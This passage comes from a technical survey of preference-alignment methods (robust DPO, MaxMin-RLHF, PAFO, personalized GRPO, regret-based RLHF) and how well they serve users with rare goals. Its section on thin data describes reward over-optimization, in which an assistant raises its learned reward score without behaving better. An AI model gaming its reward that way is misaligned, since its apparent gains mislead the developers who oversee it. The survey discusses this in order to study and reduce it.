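A large enough KL ball includes people with a rare goal. A group that makes up a share $p$ of the data, and whose examples are unlike anyone else's, lies at a KL distance of $\ln(1/p)$ from the whole, which is 3.0 for a 5% group and 6.9 for a 0.1% group. Any other 5% of the data lies at the same distance as the 5% group, so the ball can't protect that group without also guarding against every other subset of that size.

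WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples would have to move to turn one dataset into another. In practice, it adds a penalty when a small change to an example would sharply change the loss. This could help someone who words a familiar request in an unfamiliar way, but it is much less suited to someone who uses the familiar words and wants the opposite.

In one test, Xu and colleagues trained models on preferences that put most of the weight on fear and a little on anger, then moved the weight towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best near the original mixture and got much worse as the mixture changed, while both robust versions remained stable. But everyone's preferences changed together, as in Jian and Yang's similar test, so the result is weak evidence about small groups.

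*DPO-PRO*, from Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, leaves the prompts and responses alone and allows only the preferences to change. If a share $q$ of votes favor the response that the model also favors, training uses the lower share

$$\hat p = \max\left\{0,\ q - \sqrt{\rho\, q(1 - q)}\right\}.$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the share falls to 0.81 and the margin from 2.20 to 1.42. The model becomes less confident but still favors the majority's answer. $\rho$ would have to be 9 for the ball to contain the preferences of the other 10% on their own, but the tests used values from 0.008 to 0.1. If each pair has only one vote, $q$ is 0 or 1 and the method reduces to ordinary DPO.

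Kim and colleagues designed DPO-PRO for noisy labels, and its results are mixed even there. In a task where language models wrote rules for allocating health workers' phone calls, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons when 30% of preferences were flipped, compared with 45.0% for ordinary DPO. Without added noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% and ordinary DPO won 55.0%. When the instruction was to prioritize midday calls, DPO-PRO counted only 12:30 to 3 as midday, while ordinary DPO also gave some priority to calls from 10:30 to 12:30. Kim and colleagues see this as sensible caution about an uncommon interpretation, but it is less welcome to a person who meant that interpretation.

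These methods all use a fixed collection of comparisons. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) instead draws the ball around fresh data in every round. The current model writes two responses to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and training adjusts the odds between the responses to match the difference in their scores. The ball can use KL, Wasserstein or chi-square distance. The method covers changes in the prompts, responses and scores, but it depends on the reward function in the same way as group invariant learning. If the scores don't reflect a rare preference, reweighting the scored responses is unlikely to recover it.

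Sahu and Wells do remove one theoretical objection to such methods, which is the slow rate at which their error had been proven to fall. Xu and colleagues could prove only the same fourth-root rate as Jian and Yang, under which halving the error in the learned parameters takes 16 times as many examples. For simplified policies and varied enough data, Sahu and Wells prove the usual square-root rate, under which it takes 4 times as many, for their own methods and for KLDPO and WDPO. But the data must remain varied under every distribution in the ball, which is demanding when the ball is large enough to contain a small group by itself.

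### A rare goal or a mistake

High loss can also mean that a label is wrong. Suppose 1,000 people each compare the same two answers once. Of these, 950 want A and 50 want B, but 50 of those who want A are recorded as choosing B, perhaps because they clicked the wrong button. The data then has 900 records for A and 100 for B. The table shows the margin for A under each method, before and after correcting the mistakes.

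| | With 50 mistakes | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case DPO | 2.20 | 2.94 |
| Training on the highest-loss 50% | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| Training on the highest-loss 5% | 0 | 0 |
| JTT, high-loss records counted 5 times | 0.59 | 1.34 |
| KLDPO with $\tau = 1$ | 1.10 | 1.47 |
| DPO-PRO with $\rho = 0.1$ | 1.42 | 2.00 |

(For DPO-PRO, the 1,000 records count as votes on a single pair.)

With the mistakes included, every method gives the same margin as if 100 people had wanted B, because a mistaken record is identical to a sincere one in prompt, preferred answer and loss. Half of the extra weight on B therefore goes to errors. Inferring groups doesn't help by itself. A program that puts all 100 people together in a separate group, with its own reference model, would start serving B to the 50 who want A.

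Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives more weight to examples that fit badly, whereas classical robust statistics discards them. They leave open whether one algorithm can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data. In the example above, no algorithm could do both without more information.

### What could tell them apart

A second record from the same person makes it much easier to tell what they want. Suppose 5% of people want B, the rest want A, and each record has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The odds that a person wants B start at 1 to 19. Someone who wants B is 19 times as likely to produce a record for B as someone who wants A, so one such record makes the odds even. A second raises them to 19 to 1, a 95% probability. If the second record is for A instead, the odds return to 1 to 19. Among 1,000 people with two records each, about 45 of the 50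 who want B would have two records for B, and so would two or three of the other 950.

Votes from different people on the same pair don't have this effect, because the split would stay at 90% for A and 10% for B however many people voted. A developer who wants to find rare goals should therefore collect several related choices from each person and record who made them. This doesn't work for a goal that someone has only once. It also fails when mistakes are consistent, as when an annotator has misread the instructions and reverses every answer.

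People who share a rare goal may also show a pattern in what they say. In the ticket example, 60% of visitors and 20% of residents mention a hotel. If the high-loss records come from 50 visitors and from 50 residents whose records wrongly show a visitor ticket, 30 visitors and 10 residents would mention a hotel, so a high-loss record that mentions one is 75% likely to be sincere. A program can look for such patterns without knowing what they are. It trains a model on half of the high-loss records and tests whether that model predicts the other half better than the original model does. Random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn. This is a reason to prefer grouping by what people say over grouping by loss alone, though a few dozen records may be too few to reveal a subtle pattern.

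The most direct remedy is to ask users what their goals are. If 5% of them have the rare goal, a developer who contacts users at random needs about 400 answers to find 20 who have it. If half of the high-loss records are sincere, 40 answers from the people behind those records would be enough. A high loss is therefore more useful for choosing which users to ask than for judging whether a record is sincere.

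The confirmed cases can then form a small labelled validation set, which a developer needs anyway to choose settings. Each method has at least one setting, such as $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\tau$ or $\rho$, that controls how far it departs from average-case training. Average performance is a poor guide to the right value, as Idrissi and colleagues found for classifiers.

Methods for assistants also seem sensitive to these choices. When Zheng and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.05, their method's win rate in the comparisons on summaries fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, and its loss rate rose from 17.7% to 30.8%. Fu and colleagues used validation data to pick the best round of grouping. Over the first five rounds in the best run, the minority's average F1 score varied between 0.53 and 0.63, so stopping at the wrong round could have lost much of the gain over the original 0.41. Neither study compared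 settings chosen with group labels to settings chosen without them, so the size of the effect for assistants is unknown.

Twenty confirmed cases would be enough to reject a setting that fails nearly everyone with the rare goal, but not to choose between two reasonable settings. If the assistant serves half of the twenty well, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way.

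## Reward models trained on mixed users

A developer who has found people with a rare goal still has to make the assistant reflect their preferences. In RLHF, that depends on the reward model, which usually learns from everyone's comparisons pooled together.

### How one reward model averages its annotators

Suppose 100 annotators compare two recipes. Ninety of them slightly prefer recipe A, which contains peanuts. The other ten are allergic to peanuts and want recipe B. In a Bradley-Terry model, A's utility is 1 higher than B's for each of the ninety and 12 lower for each of the ten. The ninety therefore choose A 73% of the time and the ten almost never do, so A wins 66% of all comparisons. A reward model trained on these comparisons without annotator identities scores A 0.65 higher than B.

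The average of the annotators' own margins is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.3, which favors B. But the reward model averages people's choices, and an allergic annotator can do no more than choose B every time. An aversion of 12 therefore counts for hardly more than an aversion of 4. (Bradley-Terry margins are an imperfect measure of how much people care, because someone who chooses very consistently gets a large margin even on a trivial matter.)

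With more than two responses, the averaging works like an election. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model can't see, such as an allergy. They prove that if every pair of responses comes up equally often, the reward model ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often they beat the others on average. This follows because the best-fitting rewards satisfy, for every response $a$,

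$$\sum_{c} p(a \succ c) = \sum_{c} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big),$$

where both sums run over all the other responses. The right-hand side rises with $r(a)$, so a response that wins more often gets a higher reward.

A Borda count can put a response first even though most people prefer another. Suppose 100 annotators compare answers A and B and nine careless answers. Ninety prefer A to B, and B to the careless answers. The other ten prefer B to the careless answers, and the careless answers to A. A then wins 90% of its comparisons. B wins 10% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with the careless answers, which averages 91%, so B gets the highest reward. Without the careless answers, A would come first. The outcome for a minority can therefore depend on which other responses annotators see.

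Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. The developer can then treat a wide range as a sign that annotators probably disagreed.

### Whose opinions existing reward models match

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested whether seven open reward models matched some demographic groups' opinions better than others. Each model scored every possible answer to questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores into probabilities and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but their rankings of groups by closeness of match were largely similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was highest across income groups (0.91) and near zero for citizenship (0.05).

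Describing a group in the prompt hardly changed the results, and most models matched a group's opinions better without the description. So developers can't rely on such descriptions to fix a reward model. Averaging several models may not help much either if they all favor the same groups.

The models may agree partly because three of the seven came from one project, OpenAssistant. A model that gives all answers similar scores will also look closest to the groups whose opinions are most evenly divided, which could produce the same ranking in several models. Most of the data date from 2024, and most concern opinions, so they don't show whether an assistant trained on these scores would help some groups less.

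### A lower bound for the neglected group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, try to prove how much a group must lose when everyone shares one reward model. Let $\eta(u)$ be the share of the feedback that comes from group $u$, and $p_u$ the probabilities with which its members choose. With unlimited data, the shared model learns the average $\sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u$. If rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, with weights $\phi^*$ for the shared model and $\phi_u$ for the group's own, then

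$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u\| \ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon\,(1 - \eta(u))}{4D}.$$

Here $1 - \eta(u)$ is the share of feedback from other people, and $D$ is a limit on the size of the features. The term $\varepsilon$ measures how distinctive group $u$ is. It is the distance between $u$'s choices and those of some other group $j$, minus the largest distance between $j$ and any group other than $u$. The bound applies only if $\varepsilon$ is positive, which means $u$'s choices must be farther from $j$'s than any other group's are.

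With two groups and two responses, $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the groups' probabilities of choosing A, which is 0.73 for the recipes. The factor $1 - \eta(u)$ is 0.9 for the allergic annotators and 0.1 for the rest, so the shared model's prediction is off by 0.66 for the allergic annotators and by 0.07 for the others.

The main theorem carries this over to the assistant's policy. The *alignment gap* is how much KL-penalized reward a group loses by getting the shared policy instead of one trained for that group alone. In corrected form, the bound is

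$$\text{gap}_u \ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L D^2}\;\varepsilon^2\,(1 - \eta(u))^2,$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The factor $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features, and it falls to zero if some features are redundant. $L$ is 1 divided by the lowest probability that the policy gives to any response.

The published theorem omits the squares on $\varepsilon$ and $1 - \eta(u)$, but its proof squares the earlier bound and so supports at most the weaker version with the squares. The proof also drops a normalising term when it moves from policies to rewards. A language model can write so many different responses that the least likely one has a tiny probability, which makes $L$ enormous and the bound almost zero. The theorem is therefore useful for identifying what makes the gap grow, but not for estimating its size.

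The gap also has an exact formula, which follows from rearranging the KL-penalized objective:

$$\text{gap}_u = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_u),$$

where $\pi$ is the shared policy and $\pi_u$ the best policy for the group. Take the recipes, with $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives A and B equal odds. The shared policy suggests the peanut recipe 66% of the time. The gap is 0.01 for the ninety and 7.25 for the ten.

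Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem an impossibility result. They are right that a reward model with no information about who is choosing can't fit two groups that choose differently, no matter how much data it gets. This doesn't rule out a reward model that takes the user's history as an input. Using several reward models wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because the exact formula applies to every policy that treats all users alike. Such a policy can bring the gap to zero for two groups only if the same policy is best for both.

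### Several reward models and one policy

MaxMin-RLHF replaces the single reward model with a mixture and trains the policy for whichever group is worst off. It finds the groups by *expectation-maximization*, which alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on its own annotators' comparisons.

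The assignment pools everything a person has chosen, so a single mistaken choice matters less.

The policy then trains for

$$\max_\pi \min_u \ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x, y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

At each step, the training program calculates the average score of the current policy's responses under each reward model, finds the lowest average, and updates the policy to raise it. Unlike group-robust DPO, the method needs no group labels. The resulting policy has no information about which group a user belongs to.

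The published algorithm picks the worst-off group by comparing average scores directly across reward models. This is a weakness, because adding 5 to every score from one reward model changes none of the choices it predicts but can change which average is lowest. Comparing how much each group has gained over the reference model would be safer, since a constant cancels out of that difference.

In the first experiment, GPT-2 completed film reviews. A simulated majority, with 80% of the preference data, wanted positive reviews, and the minority wanted short ones. Training with one reward model made the reviews positive but left them long. MaxMin-RLHF made them both positive and short. However, a single policy could satisfy everyone here because neither group minded what the other wanted.

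The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. In one of three pairs of groups, one group wanted answers that an elementary school student could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The table shows, as percentages, how often the reward model predicted each group's choices and how often GPT-4, judging by each group's wishes, preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained Tulu2-7B's.

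| Users wanting simple and expert answers | Reward accuracy, simple | Reward accuracy, expert | Win rate, simple | Win rate, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1, one reward model | 66.8 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| 2 to 1, one reward model | 72.8 | 48.8 | 57.8 | 44.0 |
| 6 to 1, one reward model | 72.4 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 48.0 |
| 10 to 1, one reward model | 71.6 | 42.0 | 55.1 | 45.1 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5 | 60.0 |

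Reward accuracy for the smaller group fell by more than 21 points when the split between groups went from even to 2 to 1, and by only 7 more points from 2 to 1 to 10 to 1. A shared reward model can get a group's preferences wrong more often than right even when the group isn't very rare.

MaxMin-RLHF had the highest win rate for the second group in all three pairs. But it seems to have learned from evenly split users, so the fair comparison is with the 1 to 1 row. On average, it beat that row by about 4 points for the second group and 1 point for the first. With only 50 test prompts, the margin of error on a single win rate is about 14 points. Expectation-maximization sorted every user correctly by the fourth round, again with 30 users in each group. If one group had 1% of the users, two reward models might fit the data better by splitting the majority between them.

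The groups also conflicted less than their descriptions suggest. In another pair, one group wanted friendly, funny answers and the other wanted unfriendly ones. The same MaxMin-RLHF policy beat the untrained model in 57.8% of comparisons for the first group and 55.6% for the second. GPT-4's ratings probably reflected general quality as well as tone.

### Personalized reward models

Another approach gives the reward model information about the user. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is enough for people with rare preferences. Their strongest personalized baseline, P-RLHF, learns a set of numbers for each user and feeds them to the language model that does the scoring. Two other personalized baselines, VPL and GPO, infer a representation of the user from past choices.

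The users in both datasets were simulated. In Personal-LLM, 100 users each scored responses with their own mixture of ten existing reward models, though the settings made nearly every user follow just one of the ten. The minority was the 15% of users whose choices the others agreed with least. In the other dataset, DSP, 500 users each preferred one of five writing styles. One style had 60% of the users, another had 25%, and the three minority styles had 5% each.

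Zhao and colleagues also tried reweighting, and they developed a method of their own, PAFO. The table shows how often each reward model correctly predicted which of two responses a user preferred, in percent:

| | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| VPL | 50.33 | 86.71 | 30.91 | 77.18 |
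| GPO | 34.00 | 88.82 | 33.73 | 78.22 |
| P-RLHF | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| P-RLHF with reweighting | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |
| P-RLHF, then minority data only | 86.67 | 74.47 | 82.73 | 49.41 |

Every personalized model did worse for the minority than for the majority, except the one trained further on minority data alone. VPL and GPO did worse for the Personal-LLM minority than the model without personalization did.

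Most of the reweighted model's gain in minority accuracy comes from personalization rather than from the weights. Without personalization, minority accuracy is 56.67% on Personal-LLM and 31.47% on DSP. P-RLHF without weights raises it to 70.33% and 69.67%. Adding the weights raises it to 73.33% and 72.73%, a further gain of about 3 points on each dataset, which on Personal-LLM is 9 of the 300 minority test pairs. Majority accuracy rises by 0.8 points on Personal-LLM and falls by 2.0 on DSP.

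This reweighting was mild. The minority's examples counted 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as the majority's, whereas a 15% minority would need a factor of 5.7 to have equal influence. Zhao and colleagues also chose the factor that best preserved majority accuracy. Larger weights might have helped the minority more, though perhaps with a greater loss of accuracy for the majority.

### How PAFO combines its teachers

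PAFO starts with a P-RLHF model trained on data from all users, which serves as the majority's teacher. It then trains a copy further on minority data alone to serve as the minority's teacher. The copy, shown in the last row of the table, predicts minority preferences far better but loses 15 points on the majority in one dataset and 29 in the other.

A student model then learns from both teachers by *distillation*, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. For each pair of responses, the program consults the teacher for that user's group. If the teacher's margin is $m_T$ and the student's is $m_S$, the loss is

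$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma(m_S)\big] + (1 - \alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(\sigma(m_T), \sigma(m_S)\big)\big],$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's probability equals the teacher's. The group decides which teacher to consult but is not part of the student's input, so nobody has to supply a group label once training is over.

Distillation raises the student's margin with a force of $\sigma(m_T) - \sigma(m_S)$. If the teacher assigns the preferred response a probability of 88% and the student assigns it 27%, the force is 0.61. The force falls to zero once the student also reaches 88%, whereas the ordinary loss would still apply a force of 0.12. Pairs that the student has already learned therefore stop affecting the training update, and groups on which the student still lags behind the teacher have a larger share of the influence.

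On both datasets, PAFO was more accurate than P-RLHF for the minority and no less accurate for the majority. Group-specific teachers seem to matter, because minority accuracy barely changed when the majority's teacher taught everyone. But PAFO's gain over P-RLHF for the minority was only about a third of the gain the minority's own teacher had made. A developer who knew each user's group could use that group's teacher instead, which on Personal-LLM would give the minority 86.67% accuracy rather than 75.00%.

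PAFO weakens the link between accuracy and popularity, though Zhao and colleagues conclude that it breaks the link. On Personal-LLM, if other people agree with a user's choices 10 percentage points less often, the expected accuracy for that user is 4.2 points lower with PAFO, compared with 5.2 points with P-RLHF. The test users on Personal-LLM had also supplied training examples, so the results don't show how well the model would serve a new user with a rare preference.

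### Advantages measured against other people

Even if the reward model scores a minority's preferences correctly, the assistant may learn little from those scores. GRPO, the method that Panaganti and colleagues built on, compares each attempt's reward with an average. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* that if the average includes everyone, this comparison penalizes people who are hard to please.

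Suppose 80% of attempts are for users whose rewards average 0.8 and 20% are for users whose rewards average 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. The overall average is 0.70 and the overall standard deviation is 0.22. A response that earns 0.4 from a minority user is better than that group usually gets, but its advantage is (0.4 − 0.70)/0.22, or about −1.3, so training discourages it. Personalized GRPO uses the average and standard deviation of all past rewards for the user's own group:

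$$\text{advantage} = \frac{R - \mu_g}{\sigma_g}.$$

The same response then has an advantage of (0.4 − 0.3)/0.1 = 1, and training encourages it.

It isn't clear how often this problem arises. GRPO usually averages rewards over attempts at one prompt for one user, so other users' rewards don't affect the average. Wang and colleagues give that formula, but they also describe a variant that normalises "separately per cluster rather than globally", which suggests their ordinary version mixed users.

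In the main test, Qwen3-8B had to pick the next film a person would watch, with users sorted into clusters by their profiles. Personalized GRPO raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7%, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters shrank only from 12.5 to 11.3 points. In a separate comparison with four films to choose from, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.8%. VPL was nearly as accurate in the main test, at 75.3%, but its gap was 23.2 points, so a good average again hid a badly served group. Personalized GRPO gave no benefit when users were assigned to clusters at random. The worst-served cluster wasn't necessarily small, so these results are evidence about uneven service more than about rarity.

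### Accurate rewards that are hard to optimise

A policy can also fail to improve when trained on an accurate reward model. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained simulated robots for scripted users who each wanted a certain speed and, in some tests, a certain energy use or height. Each user had a separate reward model that was at least 90% accurate on held-out comparisons. Ordinary reinforcement learning still failed to satisfy many users. For a user who wanted a speed of 5, satisfaction stayed at 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with eight times as much training.

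A reward model's accuracy depends only on whether it ranks pairs of behaviors correctly. To learn from it, a policy also needs clear differences in score between the behaviors it currently produces. If a robot crawls and the user wants it to run, crawling slightly faster may raise the reward very little, so the policy has little signal for improving.

Kim and Choi's method, CurriPO, uses policies trained for some users' goals as starting points for learning other users' goals. It trains a policy for one user, saves it, and checks how well each saved policy suits every other user. Among the users whom some saved policy already serves moderately well, it picks the worst-served and continues training for that user from the saved policy that suits them best. At the end, each user gets the saved policy that their reward model scores highest.

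With 100 users and error-free feedback, average satisfaction rose from 0.35 to 0.51 in one setting and from 0.14 to 0.28 in the hardest. Total training time fell from 22 to 1.6 hours because users shared policies. Most of the benefit disappeared when training followed a single chain instead of branching from any saved policy.

The users who gained most wanted speeds far from the robot's initial speed. These users were as common as any others, because Kim and Choi drew preferences evenly across the range. But a rare goal may often be far from an assistant's usual behavior, and then a better reward model won't be enough. A developer could start from an assistant that already serves a similar goal, though a method for simulated robots may not work as well for language.

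### Errors where data are thin

During training, an assistant can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which raises its score without improving its behavior. This *reward over-optimization* should be worse for rare groups, whose reward models learn from fewer comparisons.

Suppose an assistant writes 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The responses' true rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for a common group and 2 for a rare one, roughly the ratio to expect if the rare group supplied 1% of the data and errors shrink with the square root of the sample. If rewards and errors follow normal distributions, the chosen response exceeds the average by these amounts:

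| | Gain according to the reward model | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| Common group | 1.80 | 1.73 |
| Rare group | 3.95 | 0.79 |

The rare group gains less than half as much as the common group, but under the learned reward it appears to gain more than twice as much. A max-min policy step would therefore optimize for the common group, which looks worse off, so worst-group training on learned rewards can neglect the people it is meant to protect.

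Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train the policy to withstand such errors. They treat the learned scores $\hat r$ as approximate and consider every set of true rewards $s$ for which the errors on a prompt add up to at most $\delta$. The Wasserstein distance defines this set, but only the average reward of each response matters in the end. The policy then minimises its worst regret:

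$$\min_\pi \ \max_{\|s - \hat r\|_1 \le \delta} \Big[\max_{\beta} \langle \beta, s \rangle - \langle \pi, s \rangle\Big],$$

where $\beta$ now stands for any competing policy, and $\langle \pi, s \rangle$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ when the true rewards are $s$.

A more familiar choice is to maximise the worst-case value, the lowest reward the policy could turn out to earn. The difference shows up with two responses that the reward model scores 1 and 0, when the errors may add up to 2:

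| Policy | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the higher-scoring response | −1 | 1 |
| Gives it 75% of the time | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| Flips a coin | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Maximising worst-case value leads to the coin flip, because spreading the choices limits the damage from an error on any one response. But the coin flip doesn't depend on which response scored higher. If the higher-scoring response really is much better, the coin flip picks the worse one half the time, and the lost reward counts as regret. A method that minimises regret therefore still spreads its choices, but more often picks the response that is probably better. Wang and colleagues prove that when the reward model ranks responses correctly, their method earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case-value method.

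In practice, the method adds a bonus to responses that score well but that the policy rarely gives. The allowance for error, $\delta$, can grow as the policy moves away from its starting point. Wang and colleagues tested this on a small language model, using a stronger reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. The best true improvement during training was 1.43 with their method, 1.27 with ordinary GRPO and 0.79 with the worst-case-value method. When their policy reached its best point, its improvement on the reward model used for training was 2.53, so over two fifths of the apparent gain was not real.

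The method guards against errors in the average reward across all users. If a response is worth 2 less to 5% of users than to everyone else, that lowers the average by only 0.1. To protect the rare group, a developer would probably have to apply the method to that group's own reward model, with a larger $\delta$ because there is little data on that group.

### Whether fairer scores lead to fairer help

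A personalized reward model can change what an assistant does even if the assistant has no information about the user. Suppose the reward model has learned that a peanut recipe is worth 1 more than a peanut-free one to ninety people and 12 less to the other ten. An assistant that can't tell these people apart does best by choosing the peanut-free recipe, whose average reward is 0.3 higher. If the assistant also has each user's history, it can give both groups the recipe they want. To serve both groups, the reward model and the assistant therefore both need information about the user, as in the method from Fu and colleagues that keeps a separate reference model for minority users.

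Zhao and colleagues didn't train a policy with their reward model, so they can't show whether PAFO's extra accuracy would persist during policy training. Their Personal-LLM test was also fairly easy. Each pair contrasted a user's favorite of eight responses with the least favorite, whereas a policy in training often has to choose between responses much closer in quality.

Of these studies, only the one by Chakraborty and colleagues tests how group reward models affect a language model's answers. Its results are encouraging but come from few prompts. Reward accuracy also did not reliably predict the assistant's win rate. When the users split 2 to 1, the shared reward model was right about the smaller group's preferences 48.8% of the time, and the assistant's win rate for that group was 44.0%. At 6 to 1, accuracy fell to 45.2% but the win rate rose to 48.0%. With so few prompts, this mismatch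 could easily be chance.

Fairer reward models have led to somewhat better answers for simulated minorities, as judged by a model. This work has not tested whether they lead to better help for real people with rare goals. A developer could find out by training three copies of the same assistant, one each with an ordinary, a reweighted and a PAFO reward model, then asking people with the rare preference to use all three.

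## What protecting rare goals costs

A fair test of those three reward models would also include people with common preferences, who may lose some of what people with rare preferences gain. Giving a rare goal extra weight makes training noisier, requires more data and can favor people whom no assistant could serve any better.

### Noisier training

Suppose a developer has 990 examples of a common goal and 10 of a rare one, and weights them so that each goal counts for half of the training loss. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted examples that would produce an equally noisy average:

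$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1}{q^2/10 + (1-q)^2/990},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$ and $q$ is the rare goal's share of the total weight. With $q = 0.5$ the result is 39.6, so the 1,000 examples are worth about 40. If individual examples are equally noisy, the random error in the weighted loss is about five times what it would be without weights.

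| Rare goal's share of the weight | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 1,000 | 861 | 550 | 215 | 40 | 10 |

At a 10% share, each rare example counts 11 times as much as a common one, and more than half of the effective sample remains. Most of the damage comes from raising the share above 10%.

Ten examples are too few to learn a goal reliably, however they are weighted. Larger weights let errors in those examples affect everyone else, because the rare and common goals share parameters. *STaR-DRO* (2026) notes that preference data usually contain even fewer examples per group than ordinary fine-tuning data, so reweighting every group is more likely to amplify noise. As a possible extension to preference data, it suggests concentrating on groups with persistently weak results and limiting how much weight they can gain.

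*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) reran the film-review experiment from MaxMin-RLHF with minorities of different sizes. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before the policy served it nearly as well as the majority. The paper's method learns a set of shared traits from everyone's comparisons, then fits only the mixture of those traits for each group. If there are 1,000 features and 10 traits, a small group's data has to determine 10 numbers instead of 1,000. The method raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. It should help less with a preference that has little in common with anyone else's.

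### More data and more labels

Learning theorists study the amount of data needed under the name *multi-distribution learning*. They ask how many examples it takes to bring the worst-group loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The answer depends on the number of groups, $k$, and on the flexibility of the models, $d$. (Formally, $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the models could label in every possible way.)

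*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that needs about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, close to the theoretical minimum. Extra groups therefore add to the number of examples needed instead of multiplying it. But the algorithm must be able to choose which group to sample next, and it outputs a random choice among several models. A developer who insists on one fixed model may need $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Collecting equal numbers of examples from every group in advance also makes the total needed grow in proportion to the number of groups, $k$.

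Wrong labels can remove the advantage of learning the groups together. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, study groups that all share the same best rule. Without wrong labels, learning takes about $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ examples. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, it takes at least about

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon} + k \cdot \min\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}, \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

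The second term arises because the algorithm has to check its model on each group, and telling an error rate of 25% from one of 26% takes on the order of 10,000 examples. The table compares these results for $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| | 1 group | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same best rule for all, no wrong labels | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| Same best rule for all, a quarter of labels wrong | 100,000 | 1.1 million |
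| Groups may disagree, random choice among models | 10 million | 11 million |
| Groups may disagree, one fixed model | 10 million | 1 billion |

The absolute figures mean little for a language model, which has already learned a great deal in pretraining. The ratios are more informative. A hundred groups can require anywhere from 10% more data than one group to a hundred times as much. When groups disagree, these results guarantee only the best compromise a shared model can offer, which may suit nobody.

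An assistant that knows a user's groups can do better than a compromise. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents GLHF, a method that learns a policy for all groups from one comparison per user. For a fixed prompt and list of responses, the number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and with $1/p_g$, where $p_g$ is a group's share of users. A comparison counts towards every group its author belongs to, so going from ten overlapping groups to a million roughly triples the number needed. Going from a group with 1% of users to one with 0.1% multiplies it by ten. If groups don't overlap, the smallest of $k$ groups has at most $1/k$ of the users, so the number of comparisons needed grows at least in proportion to $k$.

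Labels from small groups are expensive to collect. To get 1,000 comparisons from a group that makes up 1% of the population, a developer who recruits at random needs about 100,000 people. Choosing comparisons carefully saves some money. With six possible responses, GLHF's bound requires a third as many comparisons if each pair includes a response that the current policy is likely to give.

Expert annotators may also be available only at certain times. Bai and colleagues adapt group DRO to rounds of different sizes, but their bound implies that training needs more examples in total when the supply is uneven. If rounds alternate between one example and nine, training needs about 2.8 times as many examples as with a steady five.

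Using group labels also reduces users' privacy. GLHF needs a user's group labels during training and again whenever it responds, so a service may have to store facts such as the user's disability or religion. PAFO and last-layer retraining need less of this information, since neither uses group labels after training.

Another option is *randomized response*, in which people deliberately give a false answer with a known probability, so that no single record proves what someone's true answer is. Suppose everyone gives a false answer 10% of the time. If 30% of users belong to a group, 79% of the people recorded as members really are members. If only 1% belong, that figure falls to 8%. The same degree of privacy therefore makes the data on a rare group much less reliable than the data on a common one.

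### Groups whose loss can't fall

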